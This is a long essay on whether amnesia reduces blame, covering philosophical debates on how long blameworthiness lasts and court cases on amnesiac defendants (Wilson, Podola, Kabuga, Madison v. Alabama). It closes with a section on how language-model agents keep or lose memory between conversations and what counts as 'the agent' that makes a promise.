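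Clarke's best evidence is that we blame the dead. If death is the end of us, Hitler now has no attitudes, and the people who blame him don't suppose that he does. If blame attributed present bad attitudes, blaming the dead would always be a mistake. Khoury and Matheson say that Hitler in 1945 is blameworthy and always will be, but that no Hitler exists today to be blameworthy, a view Clarke finds incredible.

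He also mentions a way to escape blame that Khoury and Matheson's view seems to allow. A serial rapist could take a pill that he knows will turn him into a serial murderer who always respects other people's wishes about sex. He would lose the attitudes behind the rapes, and so apparently his responsibility for them. Khoury and Matheson could blame him for taking the pill, but he may no longer have the reasons he took it for, so by their standard that blame could disappear too. To prevent this, they would have to consider how he changed as well as what he is like now, and then his history would matter after all.

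Clarke still needs to explain why old wrongs bother us less. He borrows an example from Jules Coleman and Alexander Sarch about a ten-year-old, Megan, whose ball rolls into her neighbour's flowerbed. The neighbour, Anderson, screams at her until she cries. Thirty years later it would be unreasonable for her to resent him as strongly as she did then, even if he never apologised. Clarke compares this to grief. Ten years after a death the loss may be as great as ever, but it is normal and reasonable to grieve less. Megan's anger can likewise reasonably fade without Anderson becoming any less to blame.

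### A thief who has put things right

Matheson (2024) points out in *Blameworthiness Is Terminable* that one case in which blameworthiness falls even slightly would refute Clarke. He imagines a woman who commits a minor theft, but later apologises, feels guilty, compensates the victim and changes so much that stealing is no longer an option for her. The victim forgives her and trusts her again. It is hard to believe that she is exactly as blameworthy as another thief who has done none of this.

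In Matheson's view, Clarke gives no reason to think that someone who becomes blameworthy stays blameworthy. It is fitting to fear a bear with sharp teeth, but not after it has lost everything that made it dangerous. Matheson asks why blame should be different.

He also asks what fitting blame of the redeemed thief would consist of. She has paid her debts, so nobody can demand more from her. She is trustworthy, so it would be a mistake to distrust her or be disappointed in her. We could tell her that she did wrong and has put it right, but this lacks the sting of blame and is more like what we say to comfort people who blame themselves.

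In *Is Blameworthiness Terminable?*, Clarke argues that blame responds to a particular act, so it needn't change when the person does. Admiration is often different, because we commonly admire a person overall, and people can become less admirable. He also thinks that "I was guilty of that offense, but now I am not guilty of it" can't be true of any particular misdeed.

To show what blaming the thief could look like, Clarke imagines someone who knows that she has made peace with her victim but who has never confronted her about the theft. This person still means to tell her what he thinks of it, and until then won't carry on as if it had never happened. That attitude seems fitting enough in a close friend a few months after the theft, but it would seem petty in a stranger after fifty years. Clarke can accept this, because he needs only one possible person who could fittingly hold the theft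 against her. But the more he relies on merely possible blamers, the less the real people around her can learn from his view about how to treat her.

Forgiveness is a problem for both sides. Khoury's *Forgiveness, Repentance, and Diachronic Blameworthiness* describes the general puzzle. We can forgive only people who are blameworthy, but if they are blameworthy, it seems that we should blame them. Some philosophers reply that repentance makes forgiveness appropriate because the wrongdoer withdraws the insulting message her act conveyed. But if repentance also ended her blameworthiness, the victim would have nothing left to forgive. Matheson suggests that forgiveness might end her blameworthiness instead. Clarke objects that this would give the victim the power to make everyone else's blame unfitting.

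Blaming the dead remains a problem for Matheson's view. He says we can fittingly blame them by thinking back to what they were like when they were alive. In *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*, Fazeli (2026) replies that we could also think back to what living people used to be like. If Hitler's past character is enough to make blaming him fitting, it's unclear why Leon's isn't.

### Blame that runs out

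Fazeli thinks Clarke is also wrong. The redeemed thief will never be innocent of the theft, but it doesn't follow that she deserves blame for it forever. On Fazeli's account, a person is blameworthy until they have suffered all the harm they deserve for what they did. If the bank clerk deserved 10 units of harm and has suffered 6, she is still blameworthy to degree 4, whether or not she has changed.

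Harm here means any setback to a person's interests, including ones the person never finds out about. It counts as blame only if whoever imposes it does so because the wrongdoer deserves it. Fazeli's example is a financial adviser whose bad advice costs a client much of his savings. The adviser never apologises, feels no guilt and keeps giving people bad advice. The client then damages the adviser's reputation by telling others how unreliable he is. Fazeli concludes that the adviser has become less blameworthy, and that enough harm of this kind could make him entirely blameless for the advice he gave that client.

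That is hard to accept about a man who would happily do it again. We might agree that he has suffered enough and still hold the bad advice against him. But the account does explain how the dead can be blameworthy, since Fazeli argues that people's interests can be harmed after they die, for example when others damage their reputation.

It also has an unusual consequence for amnesia. If the ten-minute man's neighbours stop inviting him to parties because of the blow, he becomes less blameworthy even if he doesn't remember the blow, know why the invitations have stopped or feel hurt.

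Memory would matter more on another view Fazeli discusses. Andreas Carlsson holds that a wrongdoer deserves to feel a certain amount of guilt and stops being blameworthy after feeling it. The ten-minute man can feel guilty about the blow for only about ten minutes each time someone tells him about it. If these spells add up, he could eventually feel as much guilt as he deserves, but each time would seem to him like the first. Someone else would have to keep track, and telling him again after he had felt enough would be cruel.

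### Forgetting without changing

*Punishment and Memory*, a blog post from the University of Oxford's Uehiro Centre, separates memory from the rest of a person's psychology better than Leon's story does. It describes three imaginary people who have committed serious violent crimes. Forgetful has lost all memory of her crime but is otherwise normal. Demented has severe dementia, a memory span of about twenty seconds and no psychological connection to her past. Tenacious is like Demented except that she remembers her crime vividly and seems to feel guilt and shame when someone reminds her of it.

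The philosopher who wrote the post expects most people to find it acceptable to punish Forgetful. He thinks many, perhaps the majority, would consider it unjust to punish Demented, and far fewer would object to punishing Tenacious. These are guesses, not survey results. The experiments by Murray and others on people who forget errands don't show whether he is right, because in those stories forgetting was itself the fault. To test his guesses, researchers would have to vary an offender's memory and character separately and ask about blame as well as punishment.

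The ten-minute man resembles Forgetful, since he has lost the memory of the blow but kept his temper. His opposite is Red, the reformed prisoner in *The Shawshank Redemption*, who still remembers his crime. This is how the two of them compare with Leon and Tenacious, if Khoury is right that only the mental states behind the act matter:

| | Remembers the act | Still has the attitudes behind it | Blame if those attitudes matter | Blame if it is permanent |
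|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten-minute man | No | Yes | Undiminished | Undiminished |
| Red | Yes | Few or none | Much less | Undiminished |
| Leon at 530 | No | No | None | Undiminished |
| Tenacious | Yes | No | None | Undiminished |

Forgetting makes no difference in either of the last two columns. The ten-minute man formed his memory of the blow during and after it, so that memory can't have helped cause the blow. Even if every connection counted equally, he would be almost as blameworthy as before, because he has kept nearly all of them.

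Forgetting would greatly reduce Demented's blame only if the memory of a wrong had some special weight. The case of Tenacious doesn't show that it does. Her memory may matter because it lets her understand what people are accusing her of, which makes confronting her less pointless. It doesn't follow that she deserves more blame than Demented. The post also mentions a criminal who takes a drug to forget a crime forever. Common sense still holds him accountable, which would be strange if forgetting removed much of the blame.

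Amnesia might even make the ten-minute man's blame last longer. People often become less violent because they remember hurting others and facing the consequences. If he can't learn from such memories, he may keep his violent temper for decades, and on Khoury and Matheson's view he would remain blameworthy for as long as he had it.

### Remorse, apology and compensation

On 27 February 2008 Maciej Zientarski, who drove cars on a Polish television programme, test-drove a Ferrari with a friend, a motoring journalist. According to the Uehiro Centre's *Amnesia and remorse*, cameras filmed the car travelling at 140 to 150 kilometres an hour on a road with a limit of 50, before it hit a bridge pillar. The journalist died and Zientarski barely survived. The post uses the case to discuss how much remorse we should expect from someone who can't remember what he did.

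It describes remorse as horror at what one did to the victim, a resolve not to do anything similar, and a wish to apologise and make amends. None of these strictly requires remembering the event. A driver could watch a film of his own crash and be horrified. He might reasonably feel more horror than a stranger would, because he knows he was driving.

The feeling would probably still be different. Matheson says that people who feel guilty usually relive what they did, at least to some extent, and so may mistake their past self for their present one. He uses this to explain why reformed people go on feeling guiltier than they should. Red could make this mistake. Near the end of the film, he says he wants to talk some sense into the boy who committed the murder, but that the boy is long gone. He clearly regrets the crime, although he no longer sees himself in the person who committed it.

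The ten-minute man has the opposite difficulty. He can't relive the blow, so he may feel less guilt than he deserves to, and an onlooker could easily mistake this for callousness. It would be fairer to judge him by how he reacts when he hears what happened. If he is appalled and asks whether his neighbour is all right, he has shown about as much remorse as anyone could expect. But amnesia wouldn't explain his indifference if he shrugged and said that the neighbour probably had it coming.

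The man with amnesia will forget his resolve in ten minutes, so it is less useful than his horror. He can write himself a note to walk away when somebody insults him, but he is unlikely to read it before he throws a punch. Practice might work better, since people with amnesia can still form habits. Red doesn't need a note, because he has already become someone who wouldn't commit the crime.

An apology is easier for the ten-minute man, because only the neighbour has to remember it. If he apologises sincerely on Tuesday, the neighbour has no good reason to demand another apology on Wednesday because the man has forgotten the first. If the neighbour forgives him, it would be kind to write that down for him too, in case he later reads about the blow and thinks he still has to apologise. Red can also apologise, but he would probably have to explain that he no longer understands why he did it.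 The saintly Leon's position is stranger, since he would be apologising for a massacre he neither remembers nor can imagine wanting. Khoury and Matheson leave open whether this would count as a real apology.

The duty to compensate depends least on memory or character. Khoury and Matheson accept that Leon may owe something to the victims if he benefited from the massacre, even though they think he is no longer to blame for it. The ten-minute man caused the injury and is still to blame for it, so he should pay the neighbour's dental bill. He can do that without remembering the punch, as long as someone tells him what he owes.

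## Trying and punishing people who cannot remember the crime

The neighbour accepts the money for his tooth but also goes to the police. Months later the ten-minute man is in court, charged with assault. He doesn't remember the blow, his arrest or his meetings with his lawyer. He may be as much to blame as ever, but the court owes him a fair trial, in which he can tell his lawyer what happened, follow the evidence and testify.

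A court might reasonably try someone who has forgotten the crime, as long as he can remember the trial while it is going on. Many defendants can't remember the event, perhaps because of drink or concussion, but can follow every word of the hearing. A man whose memory lasts only ten minutes can't keep track of the hearing either, because by eleven o'clock he has also forgotten the witness who spoke at half past ten.

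### A robbery the defendant could not remember

American federal courts take their test of competence to stand trial from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Dusky v. U.S.* (1960). A defendant must have enough "present ability" to consult his lawyer with a reasonable degree of rational understanding, and must have "a rational as well as factual understanding of the proceedings against him". The test concerns his abilities at the time of the trial and doesn't mention remembering the crime.

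The D.C. Circuit applied this test to a man with amnesia in *Wilson v. United States* (1968). In October 1964, two masked men robbed a driver at gunpoint and took his car. About twenty minutes later, two men held up a pharmacy. Police chased the stolen car until it missed a curve and hit a tree. One of the men inside was dead. The other, Robert Wilson, had a fractured skull and did not wake up for three weeks.

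Wilson never remembered anything between that afternoon and waking up. The government agreed that his amnesia was real and permanent. His mind was otherwise normal, and after fourteen months the hospital holding him decided it had no grounds to keep him. One judge found him competent to stand trial, and another, sitting without a jury, convicted him of robbery and assault with a pistol.

On appeal, the government argued that amnesia can never make a defendant incompetent unless he also has a mental disease or defect. Judge Wright, writing for the court, rejected this, but he did not hold that amnesia always makes a trial unfair either. He wanted the trial judge to predict beforehand whether the defendant could have a fair trial, and then to check afterwards whether he had actually had one. The judge should consider:

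- how far the amnesia affected the defendant's ability to help his lawyer;
- how far it affected his ability to testify;
- how far other evidence could fill the gap, including evidence for any plausible alibi;
- how much the prosecution helped the defence to fill it;
- how strong the prosecution's case was;
- anything else that bears on whether the trial was fair.

If there was a substantial possibility that Wilson could have established a defence with his memory intact, the judge had to presume that he would have done so. This rule is generous because it credits the defendant with a defence that nobody has proved. The court sent the case back for detailed findings. If the trial was found to have been unfair and a retrial could not fix the problem, the charges would have to be dismissed.

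The other two judges had doubts, in opposite directions. Judge Leventhal saw little difference between Wilson and a man too drunk to remember what he did, and thought it right to hold either to account if the evidence was clear. He would have upheld the conviction, but voted to send the case back partly to avoid a three-way split. Judge Fahy thought that no court could fairly try Wilson. Because Wilson couldn't remember anything the witnesses described, Fahy thought that trying him was much like trying him in his absence. Fahy added that another hearing wouldn't help, because Wilson would be just as unable to assist his lawyer there.

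Fahy's last point is a good one. The judge has to work out whether the amnesia deprived Wilson of a defence, but Wilson is the person most likely to know, and he can't remember. This is a bigger problem for some defences than others. An alibi usually has other witnesses. But if Wilson's companion had forced him to take part, as in Leventhal's own example, the only other person who knew was dead.

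The ten-minute man has a similar difficulty with the blow. Suppose the neighbour had muttered a threat that his wife, who saw the blow, couldn't hear. The man might then have had some claim to self-defence, but neither he nor his lawyer would ever find out. He can defend himself better against the fraud charge because the notebook records what he did on each of the thirty days, though it is also the prosecution's best evidence.

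Later courts have also taken the middle course. In *United States v. Swanson*, the court declined to treat amnesia by itself as incompetence, and noted that every other court to consider the question had done the same. *Amnesia and Competence to Stand Trial* reports that the Seventh Circuit, another federal appeals court, used a similar list of factors but did not adopt *Wilson*'s two-step approach. The Seventh Circuit added whether the amnesia is temporary, which matters because it might be worth delaying the trial until the defendant's memory returns.

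Amnesia can also affect what evidence a court admits. In a case that reached the Fifth Circuit, a magistrate judge accepted that the defendant's amnesia was real but found him competent. The defendant no longer remembered the statements he had made. The magistrate called this a "real challenge" but not in itself a reason to exclude them. The trial court then announced that it intended to suppress the statements. The ten-minute man's notebook raises the same problem. If he had written "invented the burglary" as a joke, or because somebody told him to, he couldn't tell the court that a year later.

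### Podola and the missing carriage

English law was stricter. In 1959 Guenter Podola, accused of murdering a police officer in London, said he remembered nothing from before the day after his arrest. His barrister compared him to a railway engine that had lost a carriage but kept running. According to a newspaper report in Papers Past, the jury deliberated for nearly three and a half hours before deciding that the amnesia was not real.

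The Court of Criminal Appeal then considered whether real amnesia would have made any difference. Brown (1960), in the case note *R. v. Podola*, traces the test of fitness to an 1836 case, *Pritchard*. The test requires a prisoner to be intelligent enough to "comprehend the course of proceedings" and defend himself properly. Lord Parker, the Lord Chief Justice, held that "comprehend" meant only "understand". The test was not meant to protect a prisoner who could plead to the charge, knew that he could challenge jurors and could "understand the case as it proceeds". On this reading, a man who has forgotten the crime is fit for trial if he can follow the hearing.

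Brown objects in a case note that such a man follows his trial only as a spectator would. He may understand every witness, but he can't tell his lawyer which of them is wrong. Brown also criticises a Scottish decision of 1946 that the English court relied on. Under that decision, a deaf-mute prisoner could be found unfit for trial but a sane prisoner with amnesia could not, even though a deaf man who can write may be far better able to help his lawyer.

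The main argument for the narrow rule was practical. Prosecutors feared that any drunk or concussed driver would claim to be unfit for trial, and a Scottish judge had warned that requiring memory would nearly paralyse criminal justice. Brown thought this fear was exaggerated, because a prisoner found unfit could be detained for life. Few people would risk that unless they were facing hanging.

Brown's more serious objection is that the fear presupposes guilt. A concussed motorist may have driven recklessly because someone was threatening him, and that person may have fled after the crash. If the court assumes that the motorist forgot nothing useful, it may convict an innocent man. This is true, but courts also try people whose only helpful witness has died. The fairest response is probably to ask how much the defendant has lost, as *Wilson* requires. Podola had no such inquiry. The Attorney-General,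 who had appeared for the prosecution, refused permission for a further appeal, and Podola was hanged.

### Telling real amnesia from pretence

Anyone can say "I don't remember", and many defendants do. Common estimates in the forensic literature are that roughly 20 to 30 per cent of violent offenders claim some amnesia for the crime, though the figure depends a good deal on whom researchers ask. Some are lying, others were very drunk, and a few have head injuries like Wilson's.

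Doctors may find it hard to tell real amnesia from faked amnesia. The Spectator's *Unfitness* (1960), a review of a book about Podola, points out that if he was faking, he had chosen a condition so rare that doctors had almost no experience of it, and had produced the symptoms that some eminent doctors would have expected.

One method psychologists now use is to ask questions with two possible answers, such as whether the victim's coat was brown or grey. Someone who really doesn't remember can only guess, and will get about half right. Someone who is pretending may avoid the correct answers and so score lower. With 25 questions, a person who guesses has about a 2 per cent chance of getting seven or fewer right, and about a 0.2 per cent chance of getting five or fewer. A very low score is therefore good evidence that the person knows the answers.

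The test works only if both answers to each question seem equally likely to somebody who wasn't there, and if the suspect hasn't learned the right answers from the police. Even then, a careful liar can guess at random and score about half, so the test can expose some liars but can't show that anyone is telling the truth.

The ten-minute man is easier to believe than Podola was, because he forgets everything and not just the crime. A doctor can talk to him, leave for fifteen minutes and see whether he recognises her when she returns. To fake this, he would have to keep up the pretence all day, including in front of the people who bring his meals. He is also an unusually good subject for the two-answer test, since he will soon forget anything the police have told him.

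### Following a trial ten minutes at a time

If a defendant's amnesia is real, the court still has to decide whether he can follow his trial. The LCCSA, a London solicitors' association, summarises an English appeal, *R v M* (2003), involving a defendant with anterograde amnesia. His lawyers argued that his short-term memory was too poor for him to follow the proceedings or give evidence, though he thought he was fit to stand trial. The jury found him fit, and he later received a total of eight years for several sexual offences. The appeal court upheld the jury's finding, so anterograde amnesia does not automatically prevent a trial in England.

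In the case of Félicien Kabuga, judges considered how much memory a defendant needs for a much longer trial. Prosecutors accused him of helping to run a radio station that spread hatred of Tutsi during the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, and of supporting the militias who killed them. French police arrested him in 2020, when he was in his mid-eighties, after more than twenty years as a fugitive. His case went to the International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals, the United Nations court that took over the unfinished work of the tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia.

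The International Residual Mechanism for Criminal Tribunals' *Further Decision on Félicien Kabuga's Fitness to Stand Trial* (2023) lists seven abilities that judges should consider. No single ability is decisive, because the test is whether the accused can participate meaningfully with a lawyer's help. A diagnosis isn't decisive either. In 2022 one psychiatrist thought Kabuga had moderate to severe dementia and another thought he didn't have dementia. The judges found neither opinion more convincing than the other and began the trial, with hearings of two hours a day, three days a week.

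By March 2023 the two psychiatrists and a neurologist agreed that he had dementia and could not take part meaningfully in his trial. He could still enter a plea and understand the charges and the consequences of the trial, but only superficially. For example, he said he wanted the trial to end but would also like to go on living where he was, in the detention unit. He could no longer follow the proceedings, understand the evidence in detail, instruct his lawyer or testify.

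The prosecution argued that the experts had set the standard too high by expecting sophisticated analysis from the accused. The majority of the judges disagreed, holding that nobody can take part in a complex trial without "a functioning memory". They held that the accused must be able to retain information "over a period of time", process it and express a view about it. The trial involved 103 witnesses and hundreds of tapes of radio broadcasts.

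The judges did not specify how long the "period of time" had to be, and it presumably varies from trial to trial. The table applies the seven abilities to the ten-minute man. The entries for him are inferences and assume he has a patient lawyer and someone to take notes.

| Ability | Kabuga in 2023 | The ten-minute man, tried for the blow | The ten-minute man, tried for the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
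| Enter a plea | Yes | Yes, once he has heard what the witness says | Yes, once he has read his notebook |
| Understand the charges | Superficially | Yes | Yes |
| Follow the proceedings | No | Yes, with a note of what has happened so far | Doubtful after the first morning |
| Understand the evidence in detail | No | Probably, since one short account covers most of it | Doubtful where he has to compare many documents |
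| Instruct his lawyer | No | Yes, if he can speak up at once | Only on one point at a time |
| Understand the consequences | Superficially | Yes | Yes |
| Testify | No | About his character, but not about the blow | About what his notes mean, but not about writing them |

Unlike Kabuga, he can reason well about anything he still remembers. If the neighbour's wife gives evidence for eight minutes, he can follow it and tell his lawyer that she couldn't have seen his face from the kitchen. But if she contradicts something she said half an hour earlier, he won't notice. Others could read him both passages one after the other, but only if someone had spotted the contradiction first.

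Cross-examination would be especially difficult. A prosecutor could ask the defendant the same question twice, twenty minutes apart, and present any difference between the answers as a lie. The judge could prevent this by having the defendant's earlier answer read to him each time. Frequent breaks would help him less than they help most tired or anxious defendants, because after a fifteen-minute break he would not remember what the last witness had said.

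He could probably have a fair trial for the blow, because it might take only an afternoon. A trial for fraud could last weeks, and he would depend on other people to tell him what had already happened. A lawyer's summary leaves out whatever the lawyer thinks unimportant, and the man could no longer object that something important was missing. A court might reasonably find him fit for the first trial and unfit for the second.

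### What happened to Kabuga

Declaring a defendant unfit for trial can leave him with no chance of acquittal, as Kabuga's case shows. A majority of the trial judges wanted to continue with a procedure that resembled a trial but could not end in a conviction. Prosecutors argued that this would give him a chance of acquittal. His lawyers replied that it would be unfair, since he couldn't give them the information they needed to challenge the evidence. In August 2023 the appeal judges agreed that he was unfit, but ruled that the court had no power to hold such a procedure. They stayed the case indefinitely.

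The court then tried to release him, but no European state would take him. Rwanda was willing to, but he didn't want to go there, and the judges eventually found him too ill to fly there. *Order Placing on the Record the Report on the Inquiry* (2026), which contains a judge's report on his death, describes his last cell, in the prison hospital. The cell had hoists to move him in and out of bed and laminated cards to help people communicate with him. He died there on 16 May 2026, still a prisoner nearly three years after his trial had stopped.

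The court closed the case four days later, according to its notice *Termination of Proceedings in the Case Against Félicien Kabuga* (2026). The judges regretted that the trial had ended without a decision on the merits, and the presiding judge called on international courts to work out what to do with defendants who are permanently unfit to stand trial.

The ten-minute man's condition is also permanent, so if a court finds him unfit, delaying the trial won't make him fit. A court that refuses to try him for the fraud has to let him go, detain him without a verdict or find the facts in some other way. English courts can hold a hearing on whether an unfit person did the act, which is less than a full trial but could still end in his acquittal.

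### Madison v. Alabama

A person can also forget the crime after the trial. Vernon Madison killed a police officer in Mobile, Alabama, in 1985, during a domestic dispute. A jury found him guilty, and he spent most of the next three decades on death row. He then had several strokes, including major ones in 2015 and 2016, and doctors diagnosed vascular dementia. He said he could no longer remember the killing.

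Two earlier decisions governed Madison's case. In *Ford v. Wainwright* (1986), the Supreme Court held that the Eighth Amendment, which bans cruel and unusual punishments, forbids executing someone who has lost his sanity since he was sentenced. In *Panetti v. Quarterman* (2007), it clarified that this protects a prisoner whose mental illness prevents him from reaching a "rational understanding" of why the state wants to execute him. Unlike Madison, both Ford and Panetti had delusions.

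Two psychologists examined Madison in 2016. The defence's psychologist reported that he understood what an execution was but not why Alabama wanted to execute him. The court-appointed psychologist reported that he could discuss his case accurately and showed no sign of psychosis or delusion. The state judge accepted this second report, which did not mention dementia, and found Madison competent.

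A federal appeals court disagreed. According to the New York Times, Judge Beverly Martin wrote that a prisoner who is "simply blindly accepting" what others tell him has no rational understanding of his punishment. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2017, but only because federal law required deference to the state court and no earlier decision had clearly established that forgetting a crime made a prisoner incompetent. Alabama set a new execution date in 2018, but the Court halted the execution that day and agreed to hear the case without that deference.

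In *Madison v. Alabama* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five to three that failing to remember a crime does not by itself prevent an execution. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority, "Moral values do not exempt the simply forgetful from punishment". The *Panetti* standard concerns understanding, and people can understand things they don't remember. For example, someone whose mother tells him that he was sent home on his first day of school for hitting a classmate will easily follow the story.

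She also held that dementia, like delusions, can prevent an execution if it leaves the prisoner unable to understand the reasons for his sentence, because the test depends on the condition's effect, whatever the diagnosis. The state judge's latest ruling was one sentence long and referred to "insanity", and Alabama had repeatedly stressed that Madison was not delusional. Since the judge might have thought that only delusions counted, the Court sent the case back for him to reconsider.

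Justice Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, dissented mostly on procedural grounds. Madison's lawyer had persuaded the Court to decide whether a state may execute a man who can't recall his crime, then conceded that it may and argued about dementia instead. Alito also saw nothing in the record to show that the state judge had misunderstood the law. But he thought the lawyer had been right to expect to lose on memory alone, so none of the eight justices who took part (Justice Kavanaugh did not) argued that forgetting a murder is enough to prevent an execution.

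Madison never got his new hearing. AP's *Alabama inmate spared by dementia argument dies on death row* reports that he died in February 2020, aged 69. By then he was legally blind and could not walk without a frame, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Vernon Madison, Alabama Death Row Prisoner with Dementia, Has Died* (2020). The decision may help few others. The Death Penalty Information Center (2025) describes the standard for incompetence as high and exemptions as rare.

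### Understanding that lasts ten minutes

Madison's lawyers had originally argued that executing a man who can't remember his crime serves no retributive purpose. Together with Judge Martin's remark, their argument could be set out like this:

1. Punishment has retributive value only if the prisoner can understand it as a response to what he did.
2. Someone who has lost all memory of the crime has only other people's word that he did it.
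3. Accepting other people's word is not understanding.
4. So punishing him has no retributive value.

The third step is the weak one, because Judge Martin wrote of someone who *blindly* accepts what he hears, and a man with amnesia needn't do that. He can read the witness statements, ask questions and consider whether the story fits what he knows about himself. Kagan makes the same point with the example of the schoolchild. Dementia is different because it can destroy both the memory of the event and the ability to weigh the story.

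The first step is also disputed, since some people think a murderer deserves to suffer whether or not he knows why. But the Supreme Court has accepted something close to that step. It reasoned in *Ford* and *Panetti* that an execution has no retributive value if the prisoner can't grasp what the community's judgment means.

The ten-minute man would be a difficult case under this standard. Suppose he had killed the neighbour and been sentenced to death in Alabama. Each time somebody explained his sentence, he would understand it as well as anyone, but ten minutes later he would have no idea that he was going to die. Kagan writes that memory loss may combine with other impairments to make a prisoner incompetent, as when someone has trouble preserving any memories, so that "newly gained knowledge" about the crime and punishment "will be quickly forgotten".

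A prison could try to get round this by having the chaplain explain everything five minutes before the execution. The man would then die understanding why he was being executed, which is arguably all that the standard requires. But that understanding seems poor, because he would have only five minutes, probably spent mostly in terror, while other condemned prisoners have years to take in what they did and to apologise or make their peace with it if they want to. The opinion also refers to "sustaining" a rational understanding, which suggests that a brief reminder may not be enough.

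### What each purpose of punishment requires

The *Panetti* standard covers only executions. If the ten-minute man faces prison or a fine, how much he has to remember depends on the purpose of the punishment.

Prison can keep him away from possible victims whether or not he remembers why he is there. His amnesia may even strengthen the case for confining him, because he won't learn from the trouble his temper causes. But the amnesia also makes it harder to justify ever releasing him, since he won't remember anything prison teaches him. If the court only wants to prevent another fraud, warning the insurers would make more sense than imprisoning him.

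Sending someone to prison for fraud can deter other people even if he doesn't remember committing it, because they only need to know that he was punished. If courts let everyone with amnesia go, some offenders would fake it, which was the worry in *Podola*. That is a reason to test such claims carefully, but not a strong reason to punish people whose amnesia doctors have confirmed, because hardly anyone could fake the ten-minute man's condition and nobody would acquire it on purpose.

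Prison can deter the man himself in two ways. The threat of it can influence him before he acts, especially if, like KC, he gives distant outcomes roughly their normal weight. The experience of it is supposed to frighten offenders out of reoffending, but it would mostly be wasted on him. He might come out with a vague unease, like the woman who wouldn't shake Claparède's hand, but a dislike of prison surroundings won't stop him from posting a claim form. A line in his notebook saying "you went to prison for this" would do more good than the imprisonment itself and take up much less of his life.

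Whether an offender who cannot form lasting new memories can be reformed depends on what has to change. A programme that asks offenders to reflect on their crimes over several months would be useless to him unless he kept a diary of it, and even then he would read the conclusions without remembering the reflection that led to them. Practice is more promising, because he might rehearse walking away from insults every day until he does it without thinking. This would probably be slow, and his teacher would have to introduce herself again every morning.

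Condemnation is partly for the benefit of other people. When a judge declares that the man wronged his neighbour, the neighbour and the public can hear it and remember it. The man can hear it too, if the statement is short enough for him to follow. Whether he must also remember it is disputed. Someone who sees punishment as a message to the offender might want a card on the wall of his cell that explains why he is there. The card would give him a true belief about his situation whenever he read it, but each time he would also learn, with fresh shock, that he had hurt someone and was in prison.

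Desert is the hardest of these purposes to assess. If he deserves a certain amount of suffering, his memory loss matters because it affects how much he suffers in prison, though not whether he can suffer. He wouldn't get bored as other prisoners do, or count the days, because he couldn't remember yesterday. But he could also never get used to prison. If he wakes each morning expecting his own bedroom, the last morning may be as frightening as the first. A twelve-month sentence is therefore a different punishment for him than for an ordinary offender, and it's unclear whether it is heavier or lighter.

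If he deserves to suffer *in the knowledge of what he did*, the court has a further problem, because he would suffer without that knowledge for most of the year. Locke's comparison with creating someone miserable is most persuasive here, even though Locke was wrong about who struck the blow. The prison staff could keep reminding the prisoner, but a judge would not normally order them to do so every ten minutes, and such an order would be cruel.

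These purposes support different sentences for the two crimes. For the blow, a fine and regular practice at controlling his temper would achieve most of what prison could, and neither requires him to remember anything for long. For the fraud, he should repay the insurer, and the court could appoint someone to check his future claims. He can't carry out a thirty-day fraud without a notebook, but confiscating his would punish him far more severely than it would punish anyone else, because he also uses it to keep his appointments and his promises to his sister.

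## What persists in an AI agent between conversations

A language-model agent that loses its notes is much like the ten-minute man without his notebook. It can still write a polite letter and explain consumer law, but it has no record of the customer who wrote to it an hour ago.

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with instructions, tools and some form of memory, so that it can take actions such as issuing a refund. Each of these parts lasts for a different length of time.

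### Weights, context and notes

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The weights hold its general knowledge and habits and don't change while people use it, although the maker may later train a new version. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, call these models stateless because they keep no record of one request when the next arrives. A chatbot can refer back to the start of a conversation only because the software around it sends the earlier text with every new message.

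A model's context window is the text it can take into account at once. It is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words, whereas the ten-minute man's memory window is measured in time. If a customer leaves a chat open for a month, the agent may still have all of it when she comes back. But an agent that reads many documents can fill its window in an afternoon. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, mention a benchmark whose tasks can run to 200,000 tokens, roughly 150,000 English words. They also cite tests in which models made good use of much less text than their makers advertised.

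When a conversation outgrows the context window, the software has to drop or shorten some of it. Natangelo (2025), in *The Narrative Continuity Test*, points out that the oldest text drops out first, however important it is. Many systems replace it with a summary instead. Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, describes users of such systems seeing an agent work well for hours and then suddenly ask about a feature it built itself. The summary had to be written without knowing which details would matter later, and it left out some that the agent needed.

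Developers carry information from one conversation to the next by storing text outside the model and putting some of it back into the context window when the agent needs it. Menon's system, soul.py, uses two files that people can read and edit. One describes the agent's personality, values and manner, and the other logs its exchanges. The first version put both files into the window every time, which stopped working once the log grew too long. A later version searches the log for entries relevant to the current question. Menon estimates that this is enough for about 90 per cent of questions, such as what the user's name is. For the rest, such as what patterns run through all the user's conversations, the model has to summarise the log in chunks and then combine the summaries.

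### The refund

On Monday a customer called Anna tells a shop's AI agent that her new kettle leaks, and the agent promises to refund her $60. On Wednesday she opens a new conversation to ask where the money is, and the agent tells her she isn't entitled to a refund. The model's weights, the shop's instructions and the friendly manner are the same on both days, but the agent has no memory store. Whether the same agent promised the refund and then refused it depends on what "the agent" refers to.

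If the agent is the model, meaning the weights and the design they belong to, then the same agent did both. It also handled every other conversation that ran on that model, perhaps including one in which a rival shop's assistant told Anna to buy a different kettle. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out three objections to this view from the philosopher David Chalmers. They are that a model is an abstract function that needn't be running anywhere, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that it behaves so differently in different settings that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. The second objection is especially relevant to promises, because nothing in the weights changed when the agent promised Anna a refund.

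If the agent is the hardware, several agents could have taken turns making Anna a single promise, because successive messages in one conversation may go to servers in New York, Texas and California. One chip may also handle several conversations at once.

Another candidate is what philosophers call a virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation, regardless of which machines run it. On this view, the instance that promised on Monday and the one that refused on Wednesday are different agents, so the second didn't break a promise of its own. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers favours something close to this, a virtual entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation. If the shop's software had loaded the text of Monday's conversation on Wednesday, the thread would have continued, and the same agent would have made the promise and then refused.

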